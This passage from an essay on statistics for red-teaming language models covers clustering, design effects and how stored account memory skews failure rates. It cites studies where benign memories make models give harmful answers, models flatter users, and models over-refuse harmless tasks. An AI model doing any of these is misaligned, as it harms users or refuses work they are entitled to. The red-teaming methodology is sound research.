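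By the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that experiments need individual judgement. Hurlbert had already written in 2004 that every proposed experiment must be judged by its own objectives, design, possibilities and costs. The complaint about how reviewers use the term continued. In *Don't let spurious accusations of pseudoreplication limit our ability to learn*, Davies and Gray (2015) call pseudoreplication a genuine but controversial issue, particularly for studies of chance events, such as a fire, that occur at a single site.

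### Judging whether a shared influence is plausible

If independence depends on the hypothesis, a tester needs a way to judge it in her own case. Two exercises in Ruxton and Colegrave's textbook *Experimental Design for the Life Sciences* are a good starting point. In the first, students explain why five members of one family are not five independent measurements of a nation's food preferences. In the second, they consider whether family members could count as independent for any variable.

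Members of a family share a kitchen, so their tastes in food are poor candidates for independent observations. The day of the month on which each was born is a better candidate because, except in the case of twins, nothing in a household seems likely to influence it. The members are equally related in both cases, but the shared household is likely to affect only their tastes.

A red-teamer can look for such routes between the account and the result. The route is obvious if a prompt asks for a drug dose and the memory describes the user as a nurse. A route is harder to see when the prompt asks the model to complete a piece of malware and the memory holds only a preference for vegetarian recipes. But this reasoning is less reliable for language models than for families, so a tester's failure to think of a route is weak evidence that none exists. Few people would have predicted that discussing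 a budget would change a model's answers to a personality questionnaire, as it did in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

Researchers also cannot choose the unit of replication simply by being interested in something smaller. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments that treat pregnant rodents to learn about their offspring. The mothers are the genuine replicates, but researchers may resist the appropriate statistics because their hypothesis is about the offspring. Similarly, a red team that gives each account a profile can study individual answers, but it has only as many replicates of the profile as it has accounts.

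### Four claims from the same tests

Jordan (2018) points out in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* that ignoring dependence can lead researchers to apply a conclusion to the wrong population, as well as cause false alarms. The tester with 60 failures in 240 tests might be making any of four claims, each about a different target population, meaning a different set of accounts, prompts and times.

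The most modest claim is that a particular account produced a particular failure. This claim describes one event, so it involves no wider population and no sampling error. A complete record of the conversation is enough to support it, provided readers agree that the answer is unsafe.

The tester might instead claim that this account fails at a rate of 25%. The target population is then all the tests she could have run in the account with similar prompts during the same period. One account is enough for this claim, and the interval of roughly 19.5% to 30.5% is correct if earlier tests don't affect later ones. If they do, the rate may not describe any particular state of the account. Suppose 18 of the first 120 tests failed and 42 of the last 120, because memories built up. The overall rate is still 25%, but the account's failure rate rose from about 15% to about 35%, and the next test's chance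 of failing is probably closer to 35%.

A claim that accounts in general fail at 25% is much harder to support, because the target population now includes other users' accounts and the tester has sampled only one account. Bonduriansky's *Replication and generalization in evolutionary ecology* describes the subjects of that field as "unique historical entities", and the description fits an account with a year of stored chats well.

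One account shows little here, even after many tests. Suppose the tester draws an account at random and runs enough tests to know that its failure rate is exactly 25%. The average over all accounts could still be as low as 1.25%, if 5% of accounts failed 25% of tests and the rest never failed. A random draw would then pick a failing account one time in twenty. The average could also be as high as 96.25%, if 5% of accounts failed 25% of tests and the rest failed every test. Without an assumption about how similar accounts are, her result excludes only averages below 1.25% or above 96.25%, each at the 5% level.

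Real accounts surely differ less than this. If the tester had good reason to believe that every account lies within five percentage points of the average, one account at 25% would put the average between 20% and 30%. But that narrow range would come from her belief about how much accounts differ, and tests in a single account provide no evidence for that belief. She also used her own account rather than one drawn at random, and few ordinary users share its history of attack prompts.

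The last claim is that some condition, such as memory, changes the failure rate. A tester can support this claim for one account by assigning the condition to each chat at random. If chats with memory fail more often than chats without it, and she has controlled for carry-over between chats, she has shown that this account's memory raises its failure rate. Another account holds different memories, which might have a smaller effect or the opposite one. To claim that memory raises failure rates in general, she would have to repeat the comparison in several accounts.

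### The red-teamer's case for one account

Many red-teamers would say that only the first claim matters to them, because their job is to find failures before somebody else does. One set of working instructions for a nerve agent is enough to show a failure, even if the model refuses in 10,000 other tests.

Oksanen's logic supports them. "This product never gives such instructions" is a claim about every account, so one account can refute it. Milička describes most current research on language models as testing similar claims, that some model can do a certain thing, and for these it is usually enough to find one that does. Selection also stops being a statistical problem. A tester who tried 500 prompts and reports only the one that worked has given a misleading picture of the failure rate, but she has still shown that the failure exists.

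There are also practical reasons to test in one account. An attacker needs only one account and may fill its memory to make the model more compliant. A tester who does the same over several weeks may find failures that would never appear in a hundred fresh accounts. Opening and preparing more accounts also takes time that she could spend trying new attacks.

This argument is sound when the claim is that a failure is possible, and demanding more accounts before acting on a dangerous failure would be a mistake. Problems arise when people use the failure to support other claims.

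A developer deciding whether to fix a failure immediately or in next month's update needs to know how many users it could affect. The same conversation log could come from a failure that occurs in every account or in only one in 100,000. Repeating the prompt in the original account doesn't distinguish these cases, even if the failure recurs every time.

The failure may also depend on a memory state that nobody recorded. Suppose the model states a lethal dose in 90% of tests when its memory describes the user as a nurse, and never otherwise. The tester mentioned her night shift as a nurse weeks ago and has forgotten doing so. She repeats the prompt ten times, gets the dose in nine, and reports a reproducible failure. The developer tries the same prompt twenty times in a clean account, and the model refuses every time. He may conclude that the report was wrong or that a recent update fixed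 the problem, when he has actually tested a different condition.

Repeating a test in one account has another weakness. If the model complies once and the system can retrieve that chat later, the chat may make the model more likely to comply again. The repeated compliance would then be a consequence of the first instance, and the tester might never get the model to comply in another account.

A red-teamer can easily remove much of this uncertainty by repeating the prompt a few times in a second account with no history. For this purpose, those few tests are more useful than a hundred repeats in the first account. If the failure occurs in the second account too, it doesn't require the first account's memory. If it doesn't occur in repeated attempts, something about the first account may matter, and the tester can start looking for it.

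Milička recommends using only the API for research, because a chat interface doesn't let the researcher control the model version or the provider's standing instructions. Using only the API makes results easier to reproduce, but it would have missed the nurse failure, which occurs only in the product with memory.

### When no test fails

The argument from existence does not help a red-teamer who finds no failures. Milička notes that "language models cannot do this" really means that researchers failed to find a case in which one can. A series of clean tests can at most set an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends heavily on the number of accounts.

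With *n* independent tests and a true failure rate *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Seeing none rules out, at the 5% level, any *p* for which this probability is below 5%, so the upper limit on *p* is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, this limit is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 0 failures in 300 independent tests, the limit is about 1%.

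Suppose the failure occurs in every test in a share *f* of accounts and never in the others. A feature that the provider has switched on for only some accounts could produce nearly this pattern. A tester who picks one account at random has a probability of 1 − *f* of getting an unaffected one. This probability is below 5% only when *f* is above 95%, so one clean account rules out only values of *f* above 95%, whether she ran one test in it or 300.

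With *k* randomly chosen accounts, all of them clean, the limit on *f* is 1 − 0.05^(1/k):

| Clean accounts | Largest share of affected accounts not excluded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Failures that occur only some of the time in affected accounts give a less extreme picture. If each affected account fails in 10% of tests, independently from test to test, the probability that *k* accounts with *m* tests each show no failure is

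[(1 − f) + f × 0.9ᵐ]ᵏ

More tests per account shrink only the second term inside the brackets. With 300 clean tests in one account, the upper limit on the share of affected accounts is still 95%, and the limit on the average failure rate over all accounts is 9.5%. If the tester spreads the same 300 tests over ten accounts, these limits fall to 27% and 2.7%. The limit on the average rate returns to 1% only with 300 accounts and one test in each.

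All these limits assume that the tester chooses accounts at random from those she wants to describe. If she uses only new accounts, she learns little about accounts with long histories, even from 300 clean ones. The limits also assume that tests within an account don't influence each other. If the model refuses the first prompt, and the stored record of that refusal makes it refuse the next 299, she learns little more from the 300 tests than from one.

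A red-teamer may reply that nobody believes some accounts always fail while others never do. If she can show that accounts on the same plan behave almost identically for the kind of prompt in question, Oksanen's pl is close to zero and the 1% limit applies well beyond her own account. Until then, she can report 0 failures in 300 tests and a 1% limit for the account she tested, and list the similarity of other accounts as an assumption.

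## The view that dependence can be measured and adjusted for

A strict reader counts the 240 tests as one replicate, while the standard formula treats them as 240 independent tests. Survey statisticians would expect the right number to lie somewhere in between. They have long had the same problem: interviewing ten people in one village is cheaper than interviewing one person in each of ten villages, but neighbours tend to give similar answers. They measure how similar the answers within a village are and widen the margin of error to match. They call a group like the village a cluster, and in red-teaming the obvious cluster is the account.

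### From the account term to ρ

The method starts from a simple model of one test:

result = overall rate + account term + residual

The result is 1 if the test fails and 0 if it doesn't. The overall rate is the average failure rate over all accounts in the target population. The account term, which is the same for every test in an account, is that account's failure rate minus the overall rate. For example, it is +10 points if the account fails 35% of the time and the overall rate is 25%. The residual covers everything that varies from test to test, such as the prompt and the randomness in the model's wording.

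Let *A* be the variance of the account terms across accounts and *R* the variance of the residuals. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), is the share of the total variance that lies between accounts:

ρ = A / (A + R)

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is 0 if all accounts fail at the same rate, and 1 if every account either always fails or never does. When the overall failure rate is 25%, the total variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation of failure rates across accounts is √(0.1875ρ). That is about 4 percentage points when ρ is 0.01, 10 when it is 0.05, and 19 when it is 0.2. A ρ that looks negligible can therefore reflect large differences between accounts.

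ρ is also the correlation between two tests in the same account. Take the earlier population in which half of all accounts fail 40% of the time and half 10%. Its ρ is 0.12. One failure there raised the estimate for the next test from 25% to 34%, and the increase of 9 points is 0.12 times the remaining 75.

### The design effect and the effective sample size

If a tester runs *m* tests in an account and averages them, the residuals partly cancel out. The account term doesn't, because all *m* tests share it. The variance of the account's average is therefore

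A + R/m

With *V* for the total variance, *A* is ρV and *R* is (1 − ρ)V, so the same expression becomes

(V/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The average of *m* independent tests would have a variance of V/m. Clustering multiplies this variance by the term in square brackets, which statisticians call the design effect. The design effect stays the same if the tester averages over several accounts with *m* tests each. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be equally precise.

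For 240 tests in one account, the naive standard error was 2.8 points. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 239 × 0.05, or about 13. The 240 tests give about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the standard error grows by a factor of √13, to about 10 points. A 95% interval for the average over all accounts would run from roughly 5% to 45%.

The same number of tests tells her far more if she spreads them over 12 randomly chosen accounts:

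| ρ | One account, 240 tests: effective sample size | Standard error | 12 accounts, 20 tests each: effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 2.8 points | 240 | 2.8 points |
| 0.01 | 71 | 5.1 points | 202 | 3.0 points |
| 0.05 | 19 | 10.1 points | 123 | 3.9 points |
| 0.2 | 5 | 19.5 points | 50 | 6.1 points |

She can't make up for this with more tests in the one account. Its effective sample size is m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], which equals

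1 / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

The second term in the brackets shrinks as *m* grows but never reaches zero, so the expression always stays below 1/ρ. With a ρ of 0.05, tests on one account always count as fewer than 20 independent tests. The first 20 tests count as about 10, all 240 count as 18.5, and 10,000 would count as 19.96.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the design effect to red-teaming, treating families of similar prompts as clusters. Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in formulas made for independent tests gives only a rough approximation. The beta-binomial model handles counts of failures better. It gives each cluster its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1).

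The difference matters most when no test fails. Suppose the overall failure rate is 1% and a tester runs 300 tests. If the tests are independent, she has about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If they all come from one account and ρ is 0.05, the chance is about 58% under the beta-binomial model. Seeing no failures would then be the most likely outcome, though it would look like strong evidence against a 1% failure rate to someone who assumed the tests were independent.

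### Why one account cannot reveal ρ

All of these adjustments require a value for ρ, which a tester with one account cannot estimate from her results. Neither the overall rate nor the account term changes between her tests, so she can estimate only their sum. Her results would be the same if the overall rate were five points higher and the account term five points lower.

A tester with only one account cannot estimate ρ from her results, which can be proved by comparing two populations of accounts. In one, every account fails 25% of the time, so ρ is 0. In the other, half of the accounts fail 25% of the time and half fail 65% of the time, so the overall rate is 45% and ρ is about 0.16. If the tester has a 25% account, each of her tests fails with probability 25%, independently of the others, whichever population the account came from. Anything she calculates from the results has the same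 distribution in both cases, so she cannot use it to determine which population her account came from. This holds for any number of tests and any two populations that both contain her account.

The account term is constant within one account, so it produces no visible correlation among her 240 results. Finding no correlation therefore wouldn't show that clustering isn't a problem. Comparing her six studies with each other doesn't help either, since all six share that term.

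### Borrowing ρ from other data

The value of ρ has to come from other accounts. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well this kind of borrowing works on benchmarks rather than accounts. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu repeatedly drew evaluations of 40 tasks from the published results of 129 AI systems.

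When all 40 tasks came from one repository, the usual 95% interval contained the system's score on the full benchmark only 83% of the time. Qiu also tried a cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling whole repositories. Its intervals never contained that score, because there was only one repository to resample. Widening the usual interval with a ρ estimated from ten other systems restored coverage to about 95%.

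That is encouraging for a red-teamer with one account, because her problem has the same structure. But the ρ she borrows has to be close to her own. The typical ρ in this benchmark was about 0.037, and for most systems it was between 0.007 and 0.073. If she knew only that her own ρ was in that range, the standard error for her 240 tests could be anything from 4.6 to 12 points.

Qiu also warns that ρ is specific to each combination of model and benchmark. A red-teamer would therefore want a value from the same product, with similar prompts, in accounts like those she wants to describe. She would also need quite a few such accounts. On a second benchmark, of school mathematics, Qiu used pilot data to predict how much precision an evaluation would lose by drawing on few sources. The predictions were off by between −38% and +20% when the pilots were based on six original questions, and by between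 −12% and +16% when they were based on 15 or more.

### Clustered standard errors

A team with several accounts can estimate the effect of clustering from its own results. The most common way is a clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists have used for decades. The proposal that brought it into language-model evaluation was Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at Anthropic, was concerned with benchmarks that ask several questions about the same passage of text, but the formula works for accounts too:

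standard error = (1/n) × √[sum over accounts of (sum of differences in the account)²]

Here *n* is the total number of tests, and a difference is one result minus the overall average. If an account's failures are only noise, its positive and negative differences mostly cancel, and the account adds little. If the account fails unusually often, its differences add up, and squaring their sum makes them count heavily. The analyst doesn't need to know ρ.

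On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the naive 0.44. On MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times the naive one, which corresponds to an intracluster correlation (ρ) of about 0.28 under the design-effect formula.

If all accounts have the same number of tests, the clustered standard error depends only on the accounts' average failure rates, so it is close to the one obtained by following Hurlbert's advice to reduce each account to one number and analyse those numbers. The two approaches differ more when some accounts have many more tests than others.

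The formula fails when there is only one account. Differences from an average always sum to zero, so the sum for that account is zero, and so is the standard error. A tester who applied the formula to her 240 tests would report a failure rate of 25% with no uncertainty.

### The problem with few accounts

The formula still underestimates the variance when there are only a few accounts, though by less. It measures how far each account lies from the sample average, but each account's own results pull that average towards it. With *k* accounts of equal size, the formula gives on average only (k − 1)/k of the true variance, which is 50% with two accounts, 80% with five and 92% with twelve.

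Software can easily correct for this factor. The harder problem is that an estimate based on three or four account averages is itself very uncertain. The standard practice, according to *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026), is to use a *t* distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval, the usual multiplier of 1.96 then becomes 2.2 for twelve accounts, 2.8 for five and 12.7 for two. The team with twelve accounts and a standard error of 3.9 points would then report 25% plus or minus 8.6 points.

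Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studied a closely similar case in which researchers test a text classifier on several texts by each person. In simulations, standard formulas gave accurate intervals only when both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom were adjusted. A tester who only divides 240 by the design effect adjusts the sample size but not the degrees of freedom.

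There is no agreed minimum number of accounts. Didenko and colleagues cite a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters from econometrics, and warn that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to have a 5% false alarm rate can have a rate of 8% to 12%. The 95% intervals from Qiu's cluster bootstrap contained the right value 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two.

Econometricians have developed better methods for small numbers of clusters, such as the wild cluster bootstrap, which creates artificial datasets by randomly flipping the signs of all the residuals in a cluster together. But *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* notes that this bootstrap, too, is unreliable when very few clusters receive the treatment. A team that compares one memory-on account with twenty memory-off accounts would have this problem.

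### Mixed models and Bayesian intervals

A mixed model estimates the overall rate and the spread of the account terms at the same time, usually by assuming that the account terms follow a bell curve. For yes-or-no results, it does this on a logistic scale, which keeps the failure rates between 0 and 1. It works well when accounts have unequal numbers of tests. It also gives an estimate for each account, pulling the estimates for accounts with few tests towards the overall rate.

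*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, fitted a model of this kind with prompts as the clusters. The correlation between answers to the same prompt (ρ) was 0.258, and each prompt had about 20 answers. This gave a design effect of 5.9, so the 2,400 answers provided as much information as 407 independent ones.

Mixed models also give misleading results when there are few clusters. Suppose the true ρ is 0.05 and a team runs 20 tests in each of three accounts. Almost 40% of the time, the three failure rates will by chance differ no more than residual variation alone would produce. The estimated variance between accounts is then zero, and the standard error is practically the naive one. Readers may think the team has checked for clustering and found none. With twelve accounts, this still happens about 9% of the time. *Resolution Diagnostics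 for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar warning about estimates of ρ from a benchmark with 14 subject categories.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise the use of Miller's approach for small evaluations. Both the ordinary and the clustered intervals rely on a version of the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of datasets of 3 to 100 results each, with known true overall rates. In the small clustered datasets, neither kind of interval contained the true rate as often as it should. Even with 100 independent results, the ordinary 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

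Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian alternative, which they released as a Python library called bayes_evals. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the overall rate and for how much the clusters differ. The method then uses a beta-binomial model to give more weight to the combinations of these values that best explain the number of failures in each cluster. It was the only method they tried that achieved the right coverage at every sample size in the clustered simulations. Those simulations drew their true values from the method's own prior, which gave it an advantage, but Bowyer and colleagues report that it generally did no worse than the CLT intervals under other assumptions.

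Bowyer and colleagues had clusters such as reading passages in mind, so their prior needs attention before anyone uses this method on accounts. It implies a median ρ of about 0.59, with a probability of only about 2% for values below 0.2 and less than one in a hundred million for values below 0.05. A red-teamer who keeps this default assumes that accounts differ enormously. With only one account, she can't correct that assumption as she could with many. Unlike Miller's, her interval wouldn't collapse to zero width, but its width would come mostly from an assumption about reading passages. With a prior based on measured differences between accounts, the same method would be a reasonable way to use a borrowed ρ.

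### How sampling and assignment decide the question

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, the economists Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) argue that the need to cluster depends on how the researcher sampled the units and assigned the conditions. They say that correlation within groups neither proves nor rules out that need. To illustrate the problem, they ask why economists cluster by state but not by gender, although people of the same gender may also resemble each other. They also reject the practice of calculating both clustered and unclustered standard errors and using the clustered one if it is larger.

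Suppose a provider randomly samples 240 of the conversations on its service. Conversations in the same account may be very similar, but the ordinary standard error is still correct for the average over all conversations, because the provider chose each one independently. Clustering matters when a tester first picks accounts and then runs many tests in each.

In a 2017 draft of the article, Abadie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of ten million units in 100 groups. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowered it by 1 in the other half. They took random samples of about 1% of the units. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect of zero 95% of the time, while the clustered intervals were about seven times as wide and always contained it. The clustered intervals would have been correct if the 100 groups had been drawn at random from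 1,000. A researcher can't tell from the sample whether there are groups beyond those sampled.

Without carry-over, the tester with 240 tests can correctly report 2.8 points for her own account and 10 points for the average over all accounts. The 10-point figure assumes that ρ is 0.05 and that her account is a random draw.

The right standard error can also lie between the ordinary one and the clustered one. If a company has 15 accounts and a red team tests 12 of them, the usual clustered standard error is too large for a claim about that company, because it assumes that the tested accounts are a tiny share of the total. In a census sample of 2.6 million Americans, Abadie and colleagues found that clustering by state made the standard error for the effect of college on earnings 22 times as large as the ordinary one. Their own estimate, which accounts for the sample including every state,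 was about three times as large as the ordinary one.

The assignment of conditions raises a separate issue. If a team switches memory on or off for whole accounts, it has to cluster by account, which agrees with Hurlbert's rule about experimental units. If the team instead assigns memory at random to each chat, every account has tests in both conditions, and the account term drops out of the comparison:

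(overall rate + account term + effect of memory) − (overall rate + account term) = effect of memory

*Who Gets Named* compared language models on the same prompts, so differences between the prompts cancelled out. Applying the usual design effect would have made the comparison look less precise than it was. With memory, though, the effect can vary between accounts, and the standard error for the average effect over all accounts must still allow for that variation.

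### Clustering by prompt is not clustering by account

When a report on a language model mentions clustered standard errors, the clusters are usually prompts or groups of related questions. This adjusts for a different source of dependence than a shared account or memory state. Repeated answers to one prompt resemble each other because some prompts are more effective than others, and they would do so even if every answer came from a new account.

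This kind of clustering can be very strong. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompt templates. The median ρ within a problem was 0.744, because models usually passed all five runs or failed all five. By the 1/ρ rule, even unlimited runs of one problem give only as much information as about 1.34 independent results.

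Zhou and colleagues also found that the usual interval, which treats all runs as independent, was about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. For a claim about the same 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because it counted the fixed differences in difficulty between the problems as noise.

A red-teamer's results can contain both kinds of clustering. With *k* accounts, *q* prompts and *n* tests spread evenly over them, the variance of the average failure rate is

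V × [ρₐ/k + ρₚ/q + (1 − ρₐ − ρₚ)/n]

where ρₐ is the share of the variance between accounts and ρₚ the share between prompts. Suppose the tester used the same 40 prompts in each of her six studies, with a ρₚ of 0.5 and a ρₐ of only 0.05. The standard error for new prompts and new accounts is then about 11 points. The account contributes 78% of the variance, although its ρ is ten times smaller, because she has 40 prompts and only one account.

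If she clusters by prompt alone, she will report a standard error of about 5 points. Readers who see "clustered standard errors" may then believe she has dealt with the dependence between her tests, when she has left out the larger part of it. With 12 accounts, the correct standard error would fall to about 6 points, and most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the prompts. Writing new prompts would then reduce it more than opening new accounts.

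A team with many accounts and many prompts can cluster by both at once. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had a language model answer up to 116 survey questions under each of 2,700 biographical profiles, and clustered by question and by profile. The large effects, such as that of a profile's political ideology, remained clear, but several of the small effects of race and age did not.

The analyst also has to separate the effect of the account from the effect of the prompts. If each account receives different prompts, accounts with harder attacks will have higher failure rates, and the estimated ρₐ will partly measure the prompts. Qiu demonstrated this with the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark, grouping problems by subject and difficulty. The extra variation came from samples with different mixtures of subjects and difficulty, and it disappeared when Qiu held the mixture constant. The design-effect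 formula had still fitted the results fairly well, so a good fit is not enough to show that problems in a group share a common source. Giving every account the same prompts avoids this problem.

### What current tools and reports leave out

Software now makes the calculations easy. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that includes a cluster bootstrap. Its standard results table has columns for the item, model, score, benchmark category and repeat number, but not for the account. A red-teamer would have to record the account and set it as the cluster. With only one account, every resample would contain the same tests, so the program would have no variation to measure.

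Published reports rarely give readers enough information to make the adjustment. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found that none described how test results depended on each other. For example, Anthropic counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts in its report on Claude 2, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt but not a rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. Kaur proposes that every report of a clean result state the unit it counts as a trial, the estimated ρ and the effective sample size.

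Kaur is stricter about attacks that adapt to the model's answers. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. Replicating it requires starting over with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. A new chat in an account with memory on may still share state.

Carry-over also violates an assumption behind the design effect, that tests in an account resemble each other only because they share a fixed account term. Under that assumption, test 1 is as closely related to test 240 as to test 2. If the failure rate drifts as memories build up, a single ρ no longer describes the correlation between tests.

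## Whether stored memory changes later test results

Carry-over occurs only if an earlier test leaves something in the account's memory and that material changes the model's answer to a later prompt. Otherwise, tests in separate sessions share only a common background.

Researchers know much more about how memory changes answers than about what tests leave in memory. In most experiments, they give a model some facts about a user, ask it a question, and compare the answer with the one it gives without those facts.

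### PersistBench

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 samples. Each sample pairs a question with 4 to 16 short memories about an invented user. The study put the memories in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

Two hundred of the samples test for leakage between domains, where a memory about one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another. Another 200 test for sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. These samples pair memories of the user's beliefs or identity with a question that calls for an objective answer. The last 100 check whether models still use memories when they should. For leakage and sycophancy, a language model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure.

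The median failure rate across the models was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy. Leakage failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3.

These rates are per sample. Each model answered each sample three times, and one bad answer was enough to fail the sample. Red-teamers usually count single tests, so the rates for one answer per sample are a better comparison, with medians of 28% for leakage and about 87% for sycophancy. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, leaked in 32% of single answers but in at least one of three answers for 59% of samples. If every answer had independently had a 32% chance of leaking, the rate per sample would have been 69%. It is lower because answers to the same sample tend to be alike. Pulipaka and colleagues allow for this clustering in their confidence intervals.

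The benchmark can show that memory changes answers, but even the lower rates don't show how often this happens in normal use, because the researchers searched for samples that cause failures. One model wrote candidate memories and questions, three others answered the questions, and a search algorithm repeatedly varied the candidates that produced the worst answers. The researchers then kept the candidates that also caused failures in a second set of models, and human annotators removed the unnatural ones. For leakage, 204 of 875 candidates remained.

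The control experiments are more informative. In one, the researchers gave each question the memories from a different sample. Sycophancy rates across the tested models fell from 59–100% to 6–42%, and leakage also fell. In another, they removed the memories for five models, and the average sycophancy rate was about 30%. Some of that 30% may be an artefact, because the scoring model was still given the memories and may have counted coincidental agreement as sycophancy. The content of the memories caused most of the failures, and memories chosen at random did much less harm than memories chosen to fit the question.

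PersistBench normally gives the model every memory, whereas products such as ChatGPT and Gemini select relevant ones. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a version in which a second language model chose which memories to pass on. Average leakage fell from 50% to 31%, but sycophancy hardly changed. A likely reason is that a user's opinion on a subject looks relevant to a question about that subject, so selection can remove unrelated memories and still keep the ones most likely to bias the answer.

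### Harmless memories and harmful requests

Most red teams care more about requests the model should refuse than about flattery. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) took such requests from existing safety benchmarks, in eight categories including self-harm, abuse and financial crime. They had five memory systems extract memories from long dialogue histories for ten invented users. For each request, the system retrieved three memories and passed them to the model. A stateless version received the same instructions with no information about the user.

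Memory increased the average share of harmful answers in all 25 combinations of model and memory system:

| Model | Harmful answers without memory | With memory, across five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Guo and colleagues report this as a relative increase of between 15.8% and 243.7%. The largest increase is DeepSeek's, from 9.0% to 30.9%.

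All the memories were benign. Guo and colleagues call the effect "intent legitimation", meaning that ordinary facts about a user make a harmful request look innocent. In their example, the memory records that the user hikes, and the model treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires.

The effect also depended on the subject of the memories. The researchers added conversations about depression, illness, money problems, loneliness or irritability to some of the histories. In GPT-4o, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to the added theme, and stayed level or fell for other requests. If memories left by red-team tests work the same way, prompts about one subject would mostly affect later prompts about the same subject. Two tests on malware would then be more strongly correlated than a test on malware and one on medical advice, and a single ρ for the account would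 not capture the difference.

Memory also reduced harmful answers in some cases, which the averages don't show. In DeepSeek, memory raised the rate of harmful answers about self-harm from 1% to between 20% and 40%, depending on the memory system, but two of the systems lowered the rate in the privacy category from 22% to about 15%.

Guo and colleagues then added a reminder not to use personal information to excuse a dangerous request. With one memory system, this cut GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful answers from 28.7% to 19.6%, below the 23.1% rate with no memory. They take the result as evidence that intent legitimation is the main cause of the problem. But the reminder did more than cancel the effect of memory, so it may simply have made the model more cautious.

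### A biography that increases refusals

Information about the user can also make a model refuse more often. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave eight models 176 multi-step tasks that require software tools. Each task came in a harmful and a harmless version. Yildirim tested each version with no information about the user, with a short biography, and with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The biography described a project coordinator who likes reading, films and occasional travel.

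Refusals of harmful tasks mostly increased. DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7% of them with no biography, 56.8% with the biography and 61.9% with the disclosure as well. But refusals of harmless tasks also rose in several models. In Claude Opus 4.5, they went from 27.8% with no biography to 38.1% with the biography and 46.0% with the disclosure as well.

The effect of the mental health disclosure itself is uncertain. After Yildirim corrected for multiple comparisons, adding the disclosure to the biography did not significantly change any model's refusal rate. The biography alone did in some cases, including DeepSeek on harmful tasks and Opus on harmless ones. This may be the more troubling result for red-teamers, because they are less likely to suspect a stored note about films and travel than one about mental health.

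Yildirim also ran the harmful tasks with a jailbreak, a text that urges the model to ignore its rules. With the jailbreak, the biography raised Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate from 44.9% to 59.1%, but the model's average score for completing the harmful tasks also rose, from 22.8% to 28.0%. Whether the biography made this model safer therefore depends on whether a team measures refusals or completed harm.

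Yildirim's results are mostly the opposite of those of Guo and colleagues. The choice of models can't fully explain this, because both studies used DeepSeek's version 3.2, which complied more often in one and refused more often in the other. Guo and colleagues retrieved memories to suit each request, while Yildirim put the same biography before every task. One study also used single questions, while the other used long tasks with tools. Neither study separates the effects of these differences.

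A tester therefore can't tell in advance whether her account's memory makes her failure rate too high or too low, so there is no standard correction. Memory might also increase failures on some prompts and reduce them on others, leaving the overall rate almost unchanged. She would notice this only by comparing results prompt by prompt.

### Short notes and whole conversations

Two studies of sycophancy found that a stored memory often influences the model more than the conversation it came from, even though it retains only part of that conversation.

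Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model gave advice with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile extracted from that history by a language model.

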